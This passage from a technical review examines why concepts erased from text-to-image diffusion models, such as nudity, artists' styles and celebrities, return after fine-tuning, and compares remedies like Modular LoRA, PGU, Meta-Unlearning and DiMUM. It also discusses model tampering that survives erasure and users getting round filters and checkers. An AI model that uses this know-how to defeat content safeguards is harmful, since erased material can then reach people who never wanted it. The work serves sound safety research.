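The value changes only as much as the two text vectors overlap, and it moves along $g$, which depends on the new picture. Training on Elizabeth Taylor could therefore move the value for "Jennifer Aniston" without restoring Aniston's face. A car and a jeep look much alike, so restoring the model's ability to draw one can help restore the other, but a celebrity's identity depends on details that other faces lack.

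This is consistent with UCE's celebrity erasure surviving full retraining of the cross-attention layers, and with the evidence that a UCE model can still draw what it has erased. The layers that build the image keep what they learned about the erased person, but training on other people doesn't reconnect the person's name to it. DreamBooth can restore that connection because the user supplies pictures of what was erased.

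This explanation doesn't account for Brad Pitt's partial return after UCE in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, because his face should be as hard to recover from other people's pictures as anyone else's. The formula also covers only one matrix, while in a full model, changes to the text vectors or other layers could bring back an identity too.

### A proof that resurgence is inevitable

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse resurgence in a much simpler model, with a single matrix $W$ in place of the network and no prompt. The noisy latent is

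$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is a clean fine-tuning picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ plays the same role as $\bar\alpha_t$ in the DDIM formula. The matrix predicts the noise as $Wx_t$, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t(W) = \mathbb{E}\lVert Wx_t - \epsilon\rVert^2$$

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the erased subspace, the directions in the latent that represent the erased concept, and let $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ project onto it. The model counts as erased when $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, which means that it predicts no noise in those directions. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the subspace for the fine-tuning data. The gradient overlap between the two is

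$$\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C}) = \lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}})$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. The first bound says that training pushes on the erased subspace with at least a certain strength:

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t\rVert_F \ge 2\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})\,(1-\alpha_t)}$$

The second turns that push into a change in the weights:

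$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\Delta W\rVert_F \ge \frac{\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t\rVert_F}{2\big(\alpha_t\lambda^{\mathcal{C}}_{\max} + 1-\alpha_t\big)}$$

Here $\lambda^{\mathcal{C}}_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures in any erased direction. The denominator bounds the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude from these bounds that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

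One problem with the definition of overlap is that $\gamma$ can be zero even when the overlap is obvious. Suppose the fine-tuning pictures vary in two directions and the erased concept is one of them. Those pictures contain the entire erased direction, but $\gamma$ is still zero because the other direction has no part in $\mathcal{C}$. The first bound therefore guarantees nothing in this case.

More importantly, the push doesn't depend on overlap at all. Let $\Sigma_t = \mathbb{E}[x_tx_t^\top]$. The gradient of the loss is

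$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t = 2\big(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\big)$$

If $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, the term with the fine-tuning data disappears on the erased subspace, leaving

$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}$$

For an erased subspace with $k$ dimensions, the size of this gradient is $2\sqrt{k(1-\alpha_t)}$, whatever pictures the user trains on, even blank ones. The preprint's lemma gives the same result for a single direction, $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ before the factor of 2. The gradient comes from the random noise, which is present in every direction, so a model that predicts no noise in some directions can always reduce its error by predicting it there.

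The preprint also states the second bound too broadly, for any update within the erased subspace. An update of zero would violate the bound, and the derivation covers only a gradient step of the best possible length. Because variance in the erased directions is in the bound's denominator, the guaranteed weight change for a gradient of a given size is smaller when the fine-tuning pictures vary more in those directions.

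These objections concern the proof in the third version of the preprint and may not all apply to the version published in 2026.

### What happens in one dimension

A returning weight isn't the same as a returning concept, and a one-dimensional example makes the difference clear. The example isn't from the preprint, but it uses the same loss. Suppose that a picture is a single number with average zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the erased concept is any value other than zero. The matrix is then a single weight $w$, with loss

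$$\mathcal{L}(w) = w^2(\alpha\sigma^2 + 1-\alpha) - 2w\sqrt{1-\alpha} + 1$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\alpha\sigma^2+1-\alpha}$$

To see what the model would draw, subtract the predicted noise from $x_t$ and rescale the result:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,w\,x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this gives:

| Case | Weight $w$ | Predicted clean picture $\hat x_0$ |
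|---|---|---|
| "Erased" as the preprint defines it | 0 | $1.414\,x_t$ |
| After training on pictures without the concept ($\sigma^2 = 0$) | 1.414 | 0 |
| After training on pictures with the concept ($\sigma^2 = 1$) | 0.707 | $0.707\,x_t$ |

When the fine-tuning pictures don't contain the concept, the weight rises from 0 to 1.414, but the model draws nothing in the erased direction, so the concept doesn't return. When the pictures do contain it, the weight rises only to 0.707, but the concept returns. The preprint's bounds measure the change in the weight, so they are larger for the harmless case.

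The first row shows why. At a weight of zero, the sampler finds no noise to remove in the erased direction, so everything in that direction stays in the picture. The weight that removes the concept is 1.414, because the sampler then treats everything in that direction as noise. In this example, training on harmless pictures completes the erasure.

A better linear model would therefore start from $w = 1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, the weight that removes the concept. The gradient there is

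$$\frac{2\alpha\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}$$

If $\sigma^2 = 0$, the gradient is zero and the erasure stays in place, but with any larger variance, training starts to restore the component. This supports a weaker form of Suriyakumar and colleagues' claim, that overlap between the new pictures and the erased directions brings back some of what was erased. But the model learns that component from the new pictures, so this wouldn't explain how training on trout and roses brings back a complete car.

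A linear model without prompts also leaves out the way many erasures work, since UCE and ESD mostly change how the generator responds to a concept's name. An erased concept may not have its own subspace, either. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) tested a similar idea on five open language models and found that directions which strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and that safe and unsafe prompts activated overlapping representations. If image generators are similar, an erasure can't be confined to directions that only the erased concept uses.

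### Does similarity to the erased concept matter?

Explanations based on overlap predict that training on pictures closer to the erased concept will undo more of the erasure. Suriyakumar and colleagues used a fixed set of pictures for each task when they compared seven methods, but they varied the pictures in their early experiments with MACE. They sorted possible fine-tuning concepts into three equal groups by CLIP similarity to the erased ones, then drew ten concepts from each group. Resurgence was about the same for all three. It fell substantially when they instead took a model with celebrities erased and trained it on pictures of objects.

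These results seem to conflict, but CLIP similarity may be a poor measure of how strongly two concepts interact inside the generator. All three celebrity groups also shared features that the objects lacked, such as human faces and, if the captions followed the same templates, much of the caption wording. Switching from celebrities to objects would have changed the faces and the wording together.

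### Experiments that could separate the explanations

If fine-tuning mainly moves the weights back towards the original model, this should be visible in the weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\theta_E$ the erased ones and $\theta_F$ the ones after fine-tuning. The share of the erasure that fine-tuning reverses is

$$r = \frac{(\theta_F-\theta_E)\cdot(\theta_0-\theta_E)}{\lVert\theta_0-\theta_E\rVert^2}$$

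A value of 1 means fine-tuning has fully reversed the change along that direction, and 0 means it has reversed none of it. A researcher could then subtract only the reversed part from $\theta_F$ and test the model again. If the concept disappears, the reversal was necessary for its return, and if it stays, fine-tuning has restored it in another way. Subtracting an equally large change in a random direction would show whether any change of that size has a similar effect.

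The repair explanation makes a different prediction, which a researcher could check before training begins. The damage available for repair is the difference between the erased and original models' losses on the new pictures:

$$D = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta_E) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta_0)$$

Sets of pictures with a high $D$ should restore the concept more than equally similar sets with a low $D$. If pictures that the erasure didn't damage at all still bring the concept back, repair can't be the main cause.

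A researcher could test the effect of captions separately by training two models on the same celebrity photographs, with "A portrait of" in the captions for one and varied wording for the other. If the erased faces return only in the first model, the shared phrase matters more than the faces in the pictures.

Knowing which part of the network restores the concept would also help. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* traced much of the apparent success of unlearning in classifiers to a mismatch between intact internal features and the final layer. The closest equivalent in a generator is a broken link between the prompt and the layers that build the image. A researcher could copy only the fine-tuned cross-attention layers into the erased model, then start again from the erased model and copy only the other layers. If the cross-attention layers alone bring the concept back, fine-tuning has mainly repaired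 that link.

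## Can an erasure be made to survive ordinary use?

Several remedies make an erasure last longer under fine-tuning, but none works in every test. The strongest result against harmless fine-tuning comes from keeping the erasure in a separate LoRA. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity erased was fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures, 1.5% of its images contained nudity with this remedy, compared with 21.3% without it. But the remedy works only if whoever fine-tunes the model removes the LoRA first and puts it back afterwards.

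The other remedies change the weights before release, so the user doesn't have to do anything. In most of their tests, someone deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept, so the results are weaker evidence about what happens when a user retrains it on harmless pictures.

| Approach | What the developer needs | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the erasure in a separate LoRA | The original model and an erasure LoRA | Train without the erasure LoRA, then put it back |
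| Erase further in selected directions | An erased model and prompts for things that look like the concept | Nothing |
| Train against simulated fine-tuning | Pictures of the concept and of other things | Nothing |
| Teach a lasting replacement | Ordinary pictures and prompts for the concept | Nothing |
| Add noise to the weights while erasing | Pictures of the concept and of other things | Nothing |

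### Keeping the erasure in a separate LoRA

The remedy from Kim and colleagues, called Modular LoRA, follows from their sneaker experiment, in which a LoRA trained alongside an erasure apparently learned to counteract it. They saw the same thing with the Pokémon pictures. When they subtracted the Pokémon LoRA from the unedited model instead of adding it, the model drew less nudity, even for a prompt that asked for it. So the LoRA had apparently learned nudity from pictures that contained none. This was only a visual comparison, but it suggests training the user's LoRA where there is no erasure to counteract:

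1. The developer trains the erasure as a LoRA, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, and leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged.
2. The user loads $W_0$ without the erasure and trains a separate LoRA, $\Delta W_{\text{user}}$, on new pictures.
3. To generate images, the user loads both, so the weights are $W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{user}}$.

The final sum looks the same as in normal fine-tuning, but the erasure is absent during training, so reversing it can't reduce the loss. The table compares the two procedures on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same prompts and detectors as Kim and colleagues' earlier tests. The figures are percentages of images.

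| Erased content and method | Erasure LoRA during fine-tuning | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | Attached | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| Nudity, ESD | Detached | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Nudity, SDD | Attached | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| Nudity, SDD | Detached | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Harmful content, ESD | Attached | 41.4 | 60.3 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
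| Harmful content, ESD | Detached | 41.4 | 42.6 | 51.2 | 52.3 |

With SDD, the remedy completely prevented nudity from returning. With ESD, it prevented most of the increase, but nudity still nearly doubled after training on the Danbooru drawings. On clean prompts, the SDD model showed exposed body parts in 5%, 7% and 19% of images when the LoRA stayed attached, and in 0%, 0% and 1% when it didn't. Van Gogh's style also stayed closer to its level just after erasure.

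Image quality fell only slightly. Erasing nudity with a LoRA gave a Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of 17.95, compared with 17.97 for full-weight ESD and 16.54 for the unedited model. In a DreamBooth test, the remedy and full-weight fine-tuning reproduced the user's subject about equally well, with similarity scores of 0.492 and 0.479.

These averages don't show what happens when the user's subject is close to the erased concept. In the two-dimensional example, normal fine-tuning on jeeps repaired the damage that erasing "car" had done to "jeep", but it also brought back part of "car". Under Modular LoRA, the user trains on the original model, which already draws jeeps correctly, so the user's LoRA learns nothing. Reattaching the erasure then returns "car" to zero and "jeep" to its damaged value. Modular LoRA therefore preserves an erasure's side effects along with the erasure.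 Someone who trains on a subject near the erased concept could see good images of it during training and worse ones once the erasure is reattached.

The main limitation is that the method depends on whoever fine-tunes the model to detach the LoRA before training and reattach it afterward. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can do this itself, because it holds the original weights and runs the training. A developer who publishes the weights would have to publish the unerased model and rely on every user to put the erasure back. Kim and colleagues describe the method as an intermediate solution.

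### Erasing further in selected directions

Projected gradient unlearning (PGU) strengthens a model that another method has already erased. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the procedure is as follows:

1. The developer chooses things that look like the erased concept. For a golf ball, they include a ping-pong ball, a pearl, a marble and an egg.
2. The model processes prompts for these things while the program records the vectors $r$ that enter each layer.
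3. For each layer, the program finds the directions that account for a share $\gamma$ of these vectors' total squared length. A matrix $P$ projects onto those directions.
4. The model trains for 100 more steps. If ESD made the original erasure, the training uses ESD's loss again. If UCE or Receler made it, the training uses the ordinary noise-prediction loss on the chosen things.
5. At each step, the program replaces the gradient $g$ of each layer with $g' = g(I-P)$.

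As with Lee and colleagues' gradient projection, the extra training doesn't change how a layer responds to vectors in the chosen directions. That protects the marble and the egg but not the erasure, although the paper claims that PGU ensures later fine-tuning can't undo it. The algorithm projects only the gradients in the developer's 100 steps. The user's software trains with ordinary gradients, which can still change a layer's response to the erased concept whenever the concept's vectors overlap with those from the user's pictures. The matrix $P$ can affect this later training only through the weights that the extra training produced. Users could apply the projection themselves, but the remedy would then depend on their cooperation as well.

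The measured results are better than this theory suggests. The test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and followed the ten-stage fine-tuning procedure of *The Illusion of Unlearning*. The table gives the highest percentage, across all stages, of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. It also includes Meta-Unlearning, a competing remedy that the PGU paper tested the same way.

| Model | Van Gogh | Golf ball |
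|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| ESD-u with PGU | 28.6 | 40.0 |
| ESD-u with Meta-Unlearning | 35.2 | 22.5 |
| ESD-x | 19 | 55.0 |
| ESD-x with PGU | 14 | – |
| UCE | 24 | 95 |
| UCE with PGU | 14 | 95 |
| Receler | 0 | 20 |
| Receler with PGU | 0 | 25 |

PGU more than halved the return of Van Gogh's style after ESD-u. The paper reports this as complete protection, but at 28.6% the style was only just below the revival test's 30% threshold. The golf ball still returned, but at the fourth checkpoint instead of the first. PGU made no difference for the golf ball after ESD-x at any setting, and it couldn't help after UCE because UCE had never erased the golf ball.

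Some of the benefit with ESD-u may come from the 100 extra steps of erasure. The paper's main comparisons don't include a run with the same steps but no projection, which would settle this. There is some evidence that the projection matters, because Van Gogh's style returned at the eighth checkpoint when $\gamma$ was 0.3 or 0.9, but not when it was 0.5 or 0.7. The choice of protected concepts also mattered. When other sports balls replaced the marble and the egg, the golf ball returned at the second checkpoint.

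That last result also eases a common worry about such tests, that a remedy may do well only because its developers trained it on the same things they later tested. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, the fine-tuning list for the golf ball includes tennis and soccer balls. If PGU used the same list, the set of sports balls overlapped with it more than the set of lookalikes did, yet gave less protection.

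The paper doesn't report image quality or how well the strengthened models learned the new pictures. This matters because a model that learns little from fine-tuning would also recover little of the erased content.

Choosing a different erasure method helped more than either remedy. Receler alone had a lower peak for both concepts than ESD-u with either PGU or Meta-Unlearning. But Receler isn't a general solution, since *The Illusion of Unlearning* found that nudity returned strongly after its use.

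### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Meta-Unlearning makes the developer's training program act out the user's fine-tuning in advance. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, combine it with ESD, SDD, UCE or RECE. The developer supplies a forget set of pictures of the concept and a retain set of other pictures. With ESD or SDD, each round of training has four steps:

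1. Compute the usual gradient for erasing the concept.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy briefly on pictures from the forget set.
3. Score the copy. A good score means that it is still bad at drawing the erased concept and has become worse at drawing everything else.
4. Work out how the released weights should change to improve that score, and update them with this gradient and the one from step 1 combined.

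With UCE and RECE, which calculate their weights directly, the developer erases the concept once at the start and then repeats steps 2 to 4.

The score in step 3 includes deliberate damage. If someone retrains the model on the erased concept, related knowledge should "self-destruct", because concepts such as skin make it easier to relearn nudity. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set and $g_R$ the gradient on the retain set. If the simulated fine-tuning is one step of size $\tau$, the quantity to minimise is approximately

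$$-\mathcal{L}_F + \tau\lVert g_F\rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\, g_F\cdot g_R$$

where $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the loss on the forget set and $\zeta$ sets the weight of the deliberate damage. Minimising the first term keeps the model bad at the erased concept. The squared gradient makes the first steps of relearning small. The product $g_F\cdot g_R$ becomes negative, which means that a step towards the erased concept is a step away from everything else.

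Gao and colleagues designed this for malicious users, but the same gradient product should also help against accidental return. In any fine-tuning, a small training step affects the erased concept according to the product of two gradients, here $g_F$ and the gradient $g_B$ of the benign user's pictures. If those pictures resemble the retain set, $g_B$ is close to $g_R$ and the product is negative, so the loss on the erased concept rises and harmless training would move the model further from the concept. This argument covers only small steps near the released weights. But drawings on the border of nudity, such as the Danbooru set, could have a gradient closer to $g_F$, and training on them could trigger the damage meant for an attacker. The PGU paper makes a similar objection, that the method can't distinguish malicious fine-tuning from legitimate adaptation.

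The results in the PGU table are useful because they come from another group, which used pictures that were related to the erased concept but weren't meant to show it. After Meta-Unlearning, the golf ball peaked at 22.5% and never met the revival test. Van Gogh's style did meet it, at the seventh checkpoint instead of the sixth, but its peak was about half as high. Training against deliberate relearning therefore gave some protection against ordinary fine-tuning. The PGU paper concludes that PGU suits styles and Meta-Unlearning suits objects, but one style and one object are weak evidence for that, particularly when the two remedies differed by less than seven points on Van Gogh. The group was also promoting a competing method, and its test doesn't show whether Meta-Unlearning made the model worse at learning new subjects.

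Meta-Unlearning takes a lot of time and memory because the program has to calculate how changing the released weights would affect the copy after its own training. According to the PGU paper, Meta-Unlearning takes about two hours and more than 40 GB of graphics memory, while PGU takes about six minutes and 12 GB.

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two kinds of training step on Stable Diffusion 1.5, without simulating fine-tuning. One kind trains the whole U-Net on safe pictures with the ordinary loss. The other changes only the cross-attention layers, making the model worse at the unwanted concept and pushing the numbers inside each layer towards random noise. It adds this push because a model that fails to draw something can still carry the information needed to relearn it in its inner layers.

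The remedy was tested against attacks that closely matched its training. For each of 26 objects, Abdalla and colleagues used some pictures to protect the model and others of the same object for a DreamBooth attack. For artists' styles, they split 40 generated pictures the same way. Van Gogh's style returned within 100 steps after ESD, while GIFT kept it out until about step 600. After that, the protected model copied its training pictures but couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat.

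Scores for safe objects stayed close to those of the unprotected model after GIFT, but were generally much lower after IMMA, an earlier method that, unlike GIFT, simulates an attack. Every attack used pictures of the unwanted thing itself, so these results don't show whether GIFT would keep a concept erased while someone trained the model on unrelated pictures, such as roses or Pokémon.

### Teaching a lasting replacement

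Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, argue that erasures come undone because their training never settles. ESD and similar methods push the weights away from a good solution without reaching a new one, so further training on almost anything lets them slide back. Their method, DiMUM, avoids special erasure losses altogether:

1. Pair prompts for the erased concept with ordinary pictures of something else. For "Van Gogh style", these could be pictures in an abstract style.
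2. Train the model on these pairs with the usual noise-prediction loss.
3. At the same time, train it on correctly labelled pictures of everything that it should keep.

The model learns the wrong picture for the erased prompt as thoroughly as it learned the right one. Yuan and colleagues tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw 20 objects in 50 styles. They erased Van Gogh's style, then trained the model for up to 10,000 steps on pictures in the remaining styles. The table shows the highest percentage, at any point in that training, of images for which a classifier ranked Van Gogh among its top three guesses. Brackets show the Fréchet inception distance just after erasure.

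| Method | 1,000 steps of erasure | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100 (69.3) | 98 (67.4) | 91 (70.8) |
| EraseDiff | 100 (71.3) | 100 (62.7) | 98 (54.5) |
| SalUn | 78 (43.1) | 39 (41.1) | 9 (41.0) |
| Scissorhands | 60 (49.0) | 35 (45.7) | 12 (44.2) |
| DiMUM | 17 (42.7) | 2 (40.9) | 1 (48.1) |

DiMUM did best at every length of erasure, and after 1,000 or 2,000 steps it also had the best image quality. Longer erasure helped SalUn and Scissorhands a great deal too. After 5,000 steps of SalUn, the style returned in only 9% of images, and image quality was better than with DiMUM. But 5,000 steps is a quarter of the training that taught the model the 50 styles, and Yuan and colleagues consider 1,000 or 2,000 more reasonable.

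DiMUM's theory covers only fine-tuning on pictures similar to the retained ones. If the weights minimise the loss on the retained pictures, the gradient of that loss is zero, and more training on similar pictures won't change the weights. The gradient of the loss on a user's own pictures generally isn't zero. Yuan and colleagues generated the fine-tuning pictures for this test with the unerased model from the retained prompts, so they closely matched the retained pictures, which is the most favourable case for DiMUM. A set of Naruto drawings would be a fairer test of ordinary use.

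Their smaller experiment gives further reason to doubt that DiMUM reached a minimum for the retained pictures. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and erased one class at a time. At such a minimum, training on the retained pictures should have brought back the least of the erased class. Instead, for all five classes they tried erasing, it brought back more than training on new pictures of the retained classes did. For birds, the peak was 16.6% with the retained pictures and 5.5% with the new ones.

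This could mean that the erasure had not settled after 20,000 steps. Doubling the steps reduced the peaks for birds, cats and deer to below 6%, which fits that explanation. Even with the new pictures, cats had returned in 20.4% of images after the shorter erasure, so "irreversible" is still a goal for DiMUM and not yet a result.

### A lower nudity score with faster relearning

A model that rarely draws nudity may still relearn it quickly. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure the speed of relearning directly. They retrain the erased model on the unwanted pictures and add up how far its loss is above the final level at each step:

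$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[\Phi_t - \Phi^*\right]$$

Here $\Phi_t$ is the loss after $t$ steps and $\Phi^*$ is the loss of a model that has fully learned the pictures. They call this measure the relearning convergence delay, and a higher value is supposed to mean a more durable erasure.

Their method for increasing the delay has two parts. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at the unwanted pictures, while noise makes the weights harder to retrain. At each step, the new weights are

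$$\theta_t = a\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{random}} - \eta\,g_R + b\,\eta\,g_F$$

where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1, $\theta_{\text{random}}$ is a fresh set of random weights, $b$ sets the strength of the gradient ascent, and $g_R$ and $g_F$ are again the gradients on the retained and unwanted pictures. Mixing in random weights moves the model a little way back towards its state before any training.

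Tran and Woo added these parts to ESD and SalUn on Stable Diffusion. Their Fréchet inception distances aren't on the same scale as the others in this section, but lower is still better.

| Method | Fréchet inception distance | Nudity score | Relearning delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.880 | 0.413 | 538.0 |
| ESD with gradient ascent | 0.515 | 0.415 | 526.7 |
| ESD with noise | 0.510 | 0.224 | 524.1 |
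| ESD with both | 0.428 | 0.330 | 517.2 |
| SalUn | 1.938 | 0.500 | 530.4 |
| SalUn with gradient ascent | 0.627 | 0.337 | 523.8 |
| SalUn with noise | 0.742 | 0.272 | 525.4 |
| SalUn with both | 0.350 | 0.250 | 506.5 |

Adding noise to ESD reduced the nudity score by nearly half, but the model then relearned nudity slightly faster. With SalUn, using both parts of the method halved the score and gave the fastest relearning in the table. Tran and Woo acknowledge that these models are more susceptible to relearning harmful content. They suggest the Adam optimiser is responsible, because their theory assumes plain gradient descent. Their method delayed relearning in image classifiers, and they base their general claim of resistance to recovery on those results.

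The delays differ by at most 4.5%, and the table gives no margins of error, so it's safer to conclude that the method didn't slow relearning than that it sped it up. The method clearly improved the nudity score, so measuring that score alone would not have revealed this problem.

The delay is hard to interpret because it mixes the speed of relearning with how bad the model was at the start. Suppose one model starts 8 units above the final loss and halves the gap at each step. Its delay is $8+4+2+\dots = 16$. Another starts only 4 units above and closes a quarter of the gap each time, so its delay is $4+3+2.25+\dots = 16$. By this measure the two models are equally durable, although the second relearns more slowly. Within each group in the table, the longer the delay, the higher the Fréchet inception distance, meaning worse pictures. A long delay may therefore partly reflect general damage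 to the model.

### Filtering, checking and testing again

A developer can also leave the erasure alone and try to catch erased content that returns. *HOSE* (2026) classes data cleaning, prompt filters and output checkers as surface-level patches, because users can often get round them with clever prompts or fine-tuning. This objection matters less for benign users, who have no reason to get round anything. Fine-tuning also changes the generator but not the checker, so a checker that runs on finished images can still catch nudity that returns by accident.

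Filtering the fine-tuning data is the least promising of these measures, because harmless pictures that pass the filter can still undo the erasure.

An output checker can catch an erased concept without anyone knowing why it returned. After full-weight ESD and Naruto training, a checker that caught nine out of ten nude images would have cut the rate on clean prompts from 11% to 1.1%, about the same as Modular LoRA's 1% in the same test. Real checkers may catch far fewer, since human annotators found much more nudity than NudeNet did in Komaei Koma and colleagues' seed test. A checker can also be less accurate on a new drawing style, which is often what the user has just taught the model. And checking requires a detector for the erased concept, which is easier to get for nudity than for a little-known painter's style.

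The same blind spots affect the evidence for the remedies. If NudeNet misses much of the nudity in drawings, the rates in Kim and colleagues' table are too low both with and without Modular LoRA. The comparison between the two can still be right, but a rate of 1.5% wouldn't mean that the user almost never sees nudity.

The most general measure is to repeat the erasure test after every change to the model. This suits the way many developers work. As Suriyakumar and colleagues point out, developers often update existing models in steps, adding concepts with fine-tuning and removing others with erasure. The number of images a test needs depends on the rate the developer is willing to accept. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding nothing in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. To keep that chance below 5%, a developer needs about $3/p$ images:

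| Highest acceptable rate | Images needed, all clean |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hold only if the detector is perfect, and they apply only to the kind of prompt tested. A useful test would include the concept's name, its synonyms and ordinary prompts like those the model's users write, with several seeds for each.

If the test fails, the developer has to erase the concept again. Repeating the erasure on the already edited model risks the damage that builds up over repeated edits. A developer who still has the original weights can avoid this by fine-tuning the original model first and erasing the concept last. UCE makes the erasure quick, although erasing last could damage the newly learned subject. This approach requires access to the unerased weights, as Modular LoRA does, and none of the studies in this section compares the two methods.

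A hobbyist who downloads an erased model usually has neither the original weights nor test prompts. The developer could publish the prompts, the detector and the expected detection rates with the model, so that anyone who fine-tunes it can run the same check before sharing the result.

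## How does accidental reactivation differ from deliberate misuse?

Someone who wants erased content can keep trying until one method works, while someone who doesn't want it is affected by how often it appears in normal use. A model can therefore do well at preventing deliberate misuse and badly at preventing accidental reactivation, or the reverse. No one knows how often erased content returns by accident outside the laboratory.

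In the second version of their paper, Liu and Zhang touch on both risks when they briefly remark that benign users might also trigger erased content unintentionally, in deployments nobody expected. Their experiments don't test this, because they brought the erased concepts back on purpose. They also say they weren't trying to maximise recovery. Their results therefore don't measure how often accidents happen, and a determined person might recover more erased content than they did.

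### Four people who might see the erased content

The people who see erased content are in very different positions, even when they produce the same picture.

| Person | Wants the content? | Source of the failure | What the person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user of an unchanged erased model | No | The erasure didn't cover the prompt, seed or input | Whether the picture suits the request |
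| Well-meaning customiser | No | Harmless training weakened the erasure | Whether the new style or subject looks right |
| Innocent user of a sabotaged model | No | Someone tampered with the model | Whether the picture suits the request |
| Person seeking the content | Yes | That person's own efforts | Whether the content came back |

Kim and colleagues describe two kinds of customiser. One trains a model at home and relies on its built-in safeguards, often unaware that training can weaken them. The other uses a company's fine-tuning service. The company keeps the weights private and filters the customer's pictures, but the erasure can still fail. A customiser who shares the resulting model also exposes everyone who downloads it, and those people may not know that content had been erased from the original model.

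*Erased but Not Forgotten* shows that someone can tamper with a model before a developer erases a concept, so that the content can still return afterwards. An innocent user of that model would generate the content by accident, but how often this happens depends on the tampering, so accident rates from untampered models can't predict it.

A large research literature shows that people who try to defeat an erasure often succeed. By contrast, an owner who teaches an erased model to draw her own dog isn't trying to defeat a safeguard. Liu and Zhang see a potential paradox in combining personalisation, which exists to add what a user wants, with erasure, which exists to keep some of it out. It can be hard to distinguish ordinary use from deliberate recovery, because the same training run could be either and the resulting weights wouldn't show which.

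### Who is looking for the fault?

A person who deliberately seeks erased content knows when the erasure has failed, but a benign user isn't looking for a failure and may not recognise one. For example, a user who doesn't know an erased celebrity won't recognise their face in a crowd scene. Someone who customises a model by training it on sneakers will check how well it draws sneakers, not whether it now draws nudity.

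Whether reactivation is accidental or deliberate affects how well a test predicts future failures. Ordinary users never wanted the blocked content, so they don't change their prompts when a developer blocks it. If their habits stay the same, the failure rate on a representative sample of this month's prompts is a reasonable forecast of next month's rate. An attacker who fails will try something else, so one failed attack is little evidence of whether the next will fail.

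*ART* argues that safety for benign users matters more than resistance to attackers because harmless prompts are harder to filter than adversarial ones and most users are benign. The first reason applies to prompt filters, but a checker that examines the finished picture can work regardless of the prompt. Having many benign users creates many chances for an accident, but that doesn't mean accidents produce most of the unwanted images. Suppose that 10,000 people make 100 images each and 300 of the million show erased content by accident. One person who deliberately makes 1,000 such images produces more than all the others combined.

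Accidental nudity or violence mainly harms the person who sees it, though Kim and colleagues also worry that users may unknowingly pass it on to vulnerable audiences. By contrast, someone who deliberately makes a sexual image of a real person can choose the victim and distribute the picture.

### What a small rate means in a million images

If each image has a probability $p$ of showing erased content, a service that makes $N$ images can expect $Np$ of them to show it. Suriyakumar and colleagues found an incidental rate of 0.03% after UCE had erased five objects. At that rate ($p = 0.0003$), a service would expect 300 such images in a million. The rate comes from a small test on objects, so a service can't use it to predict how much nudity to expect.

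A laboratory test could easily miss a failure rate this low. When $p = 0.0003$, 2,000 independent images have about a 55% chance of containing no failures. If the test finds none, it can rule out only rates above about 0.15% at 95% confidence, because a rate of 0.15% would still produce no failures about one time in 20.

| True rate | Expected failures in a million images | Chance that 2,000 images show none |
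|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 82% |
| 0.03% | 300 | 55% |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 5% |

The trials have to be independent, and images from the same prompt usually aren't. For example, a researcher could get 2,000 images by running 20 prompts on 100 seeds each. Even if none of those prompts failed, up to 14% of all prompts could still be prone to failure, because the test sampled only 20.

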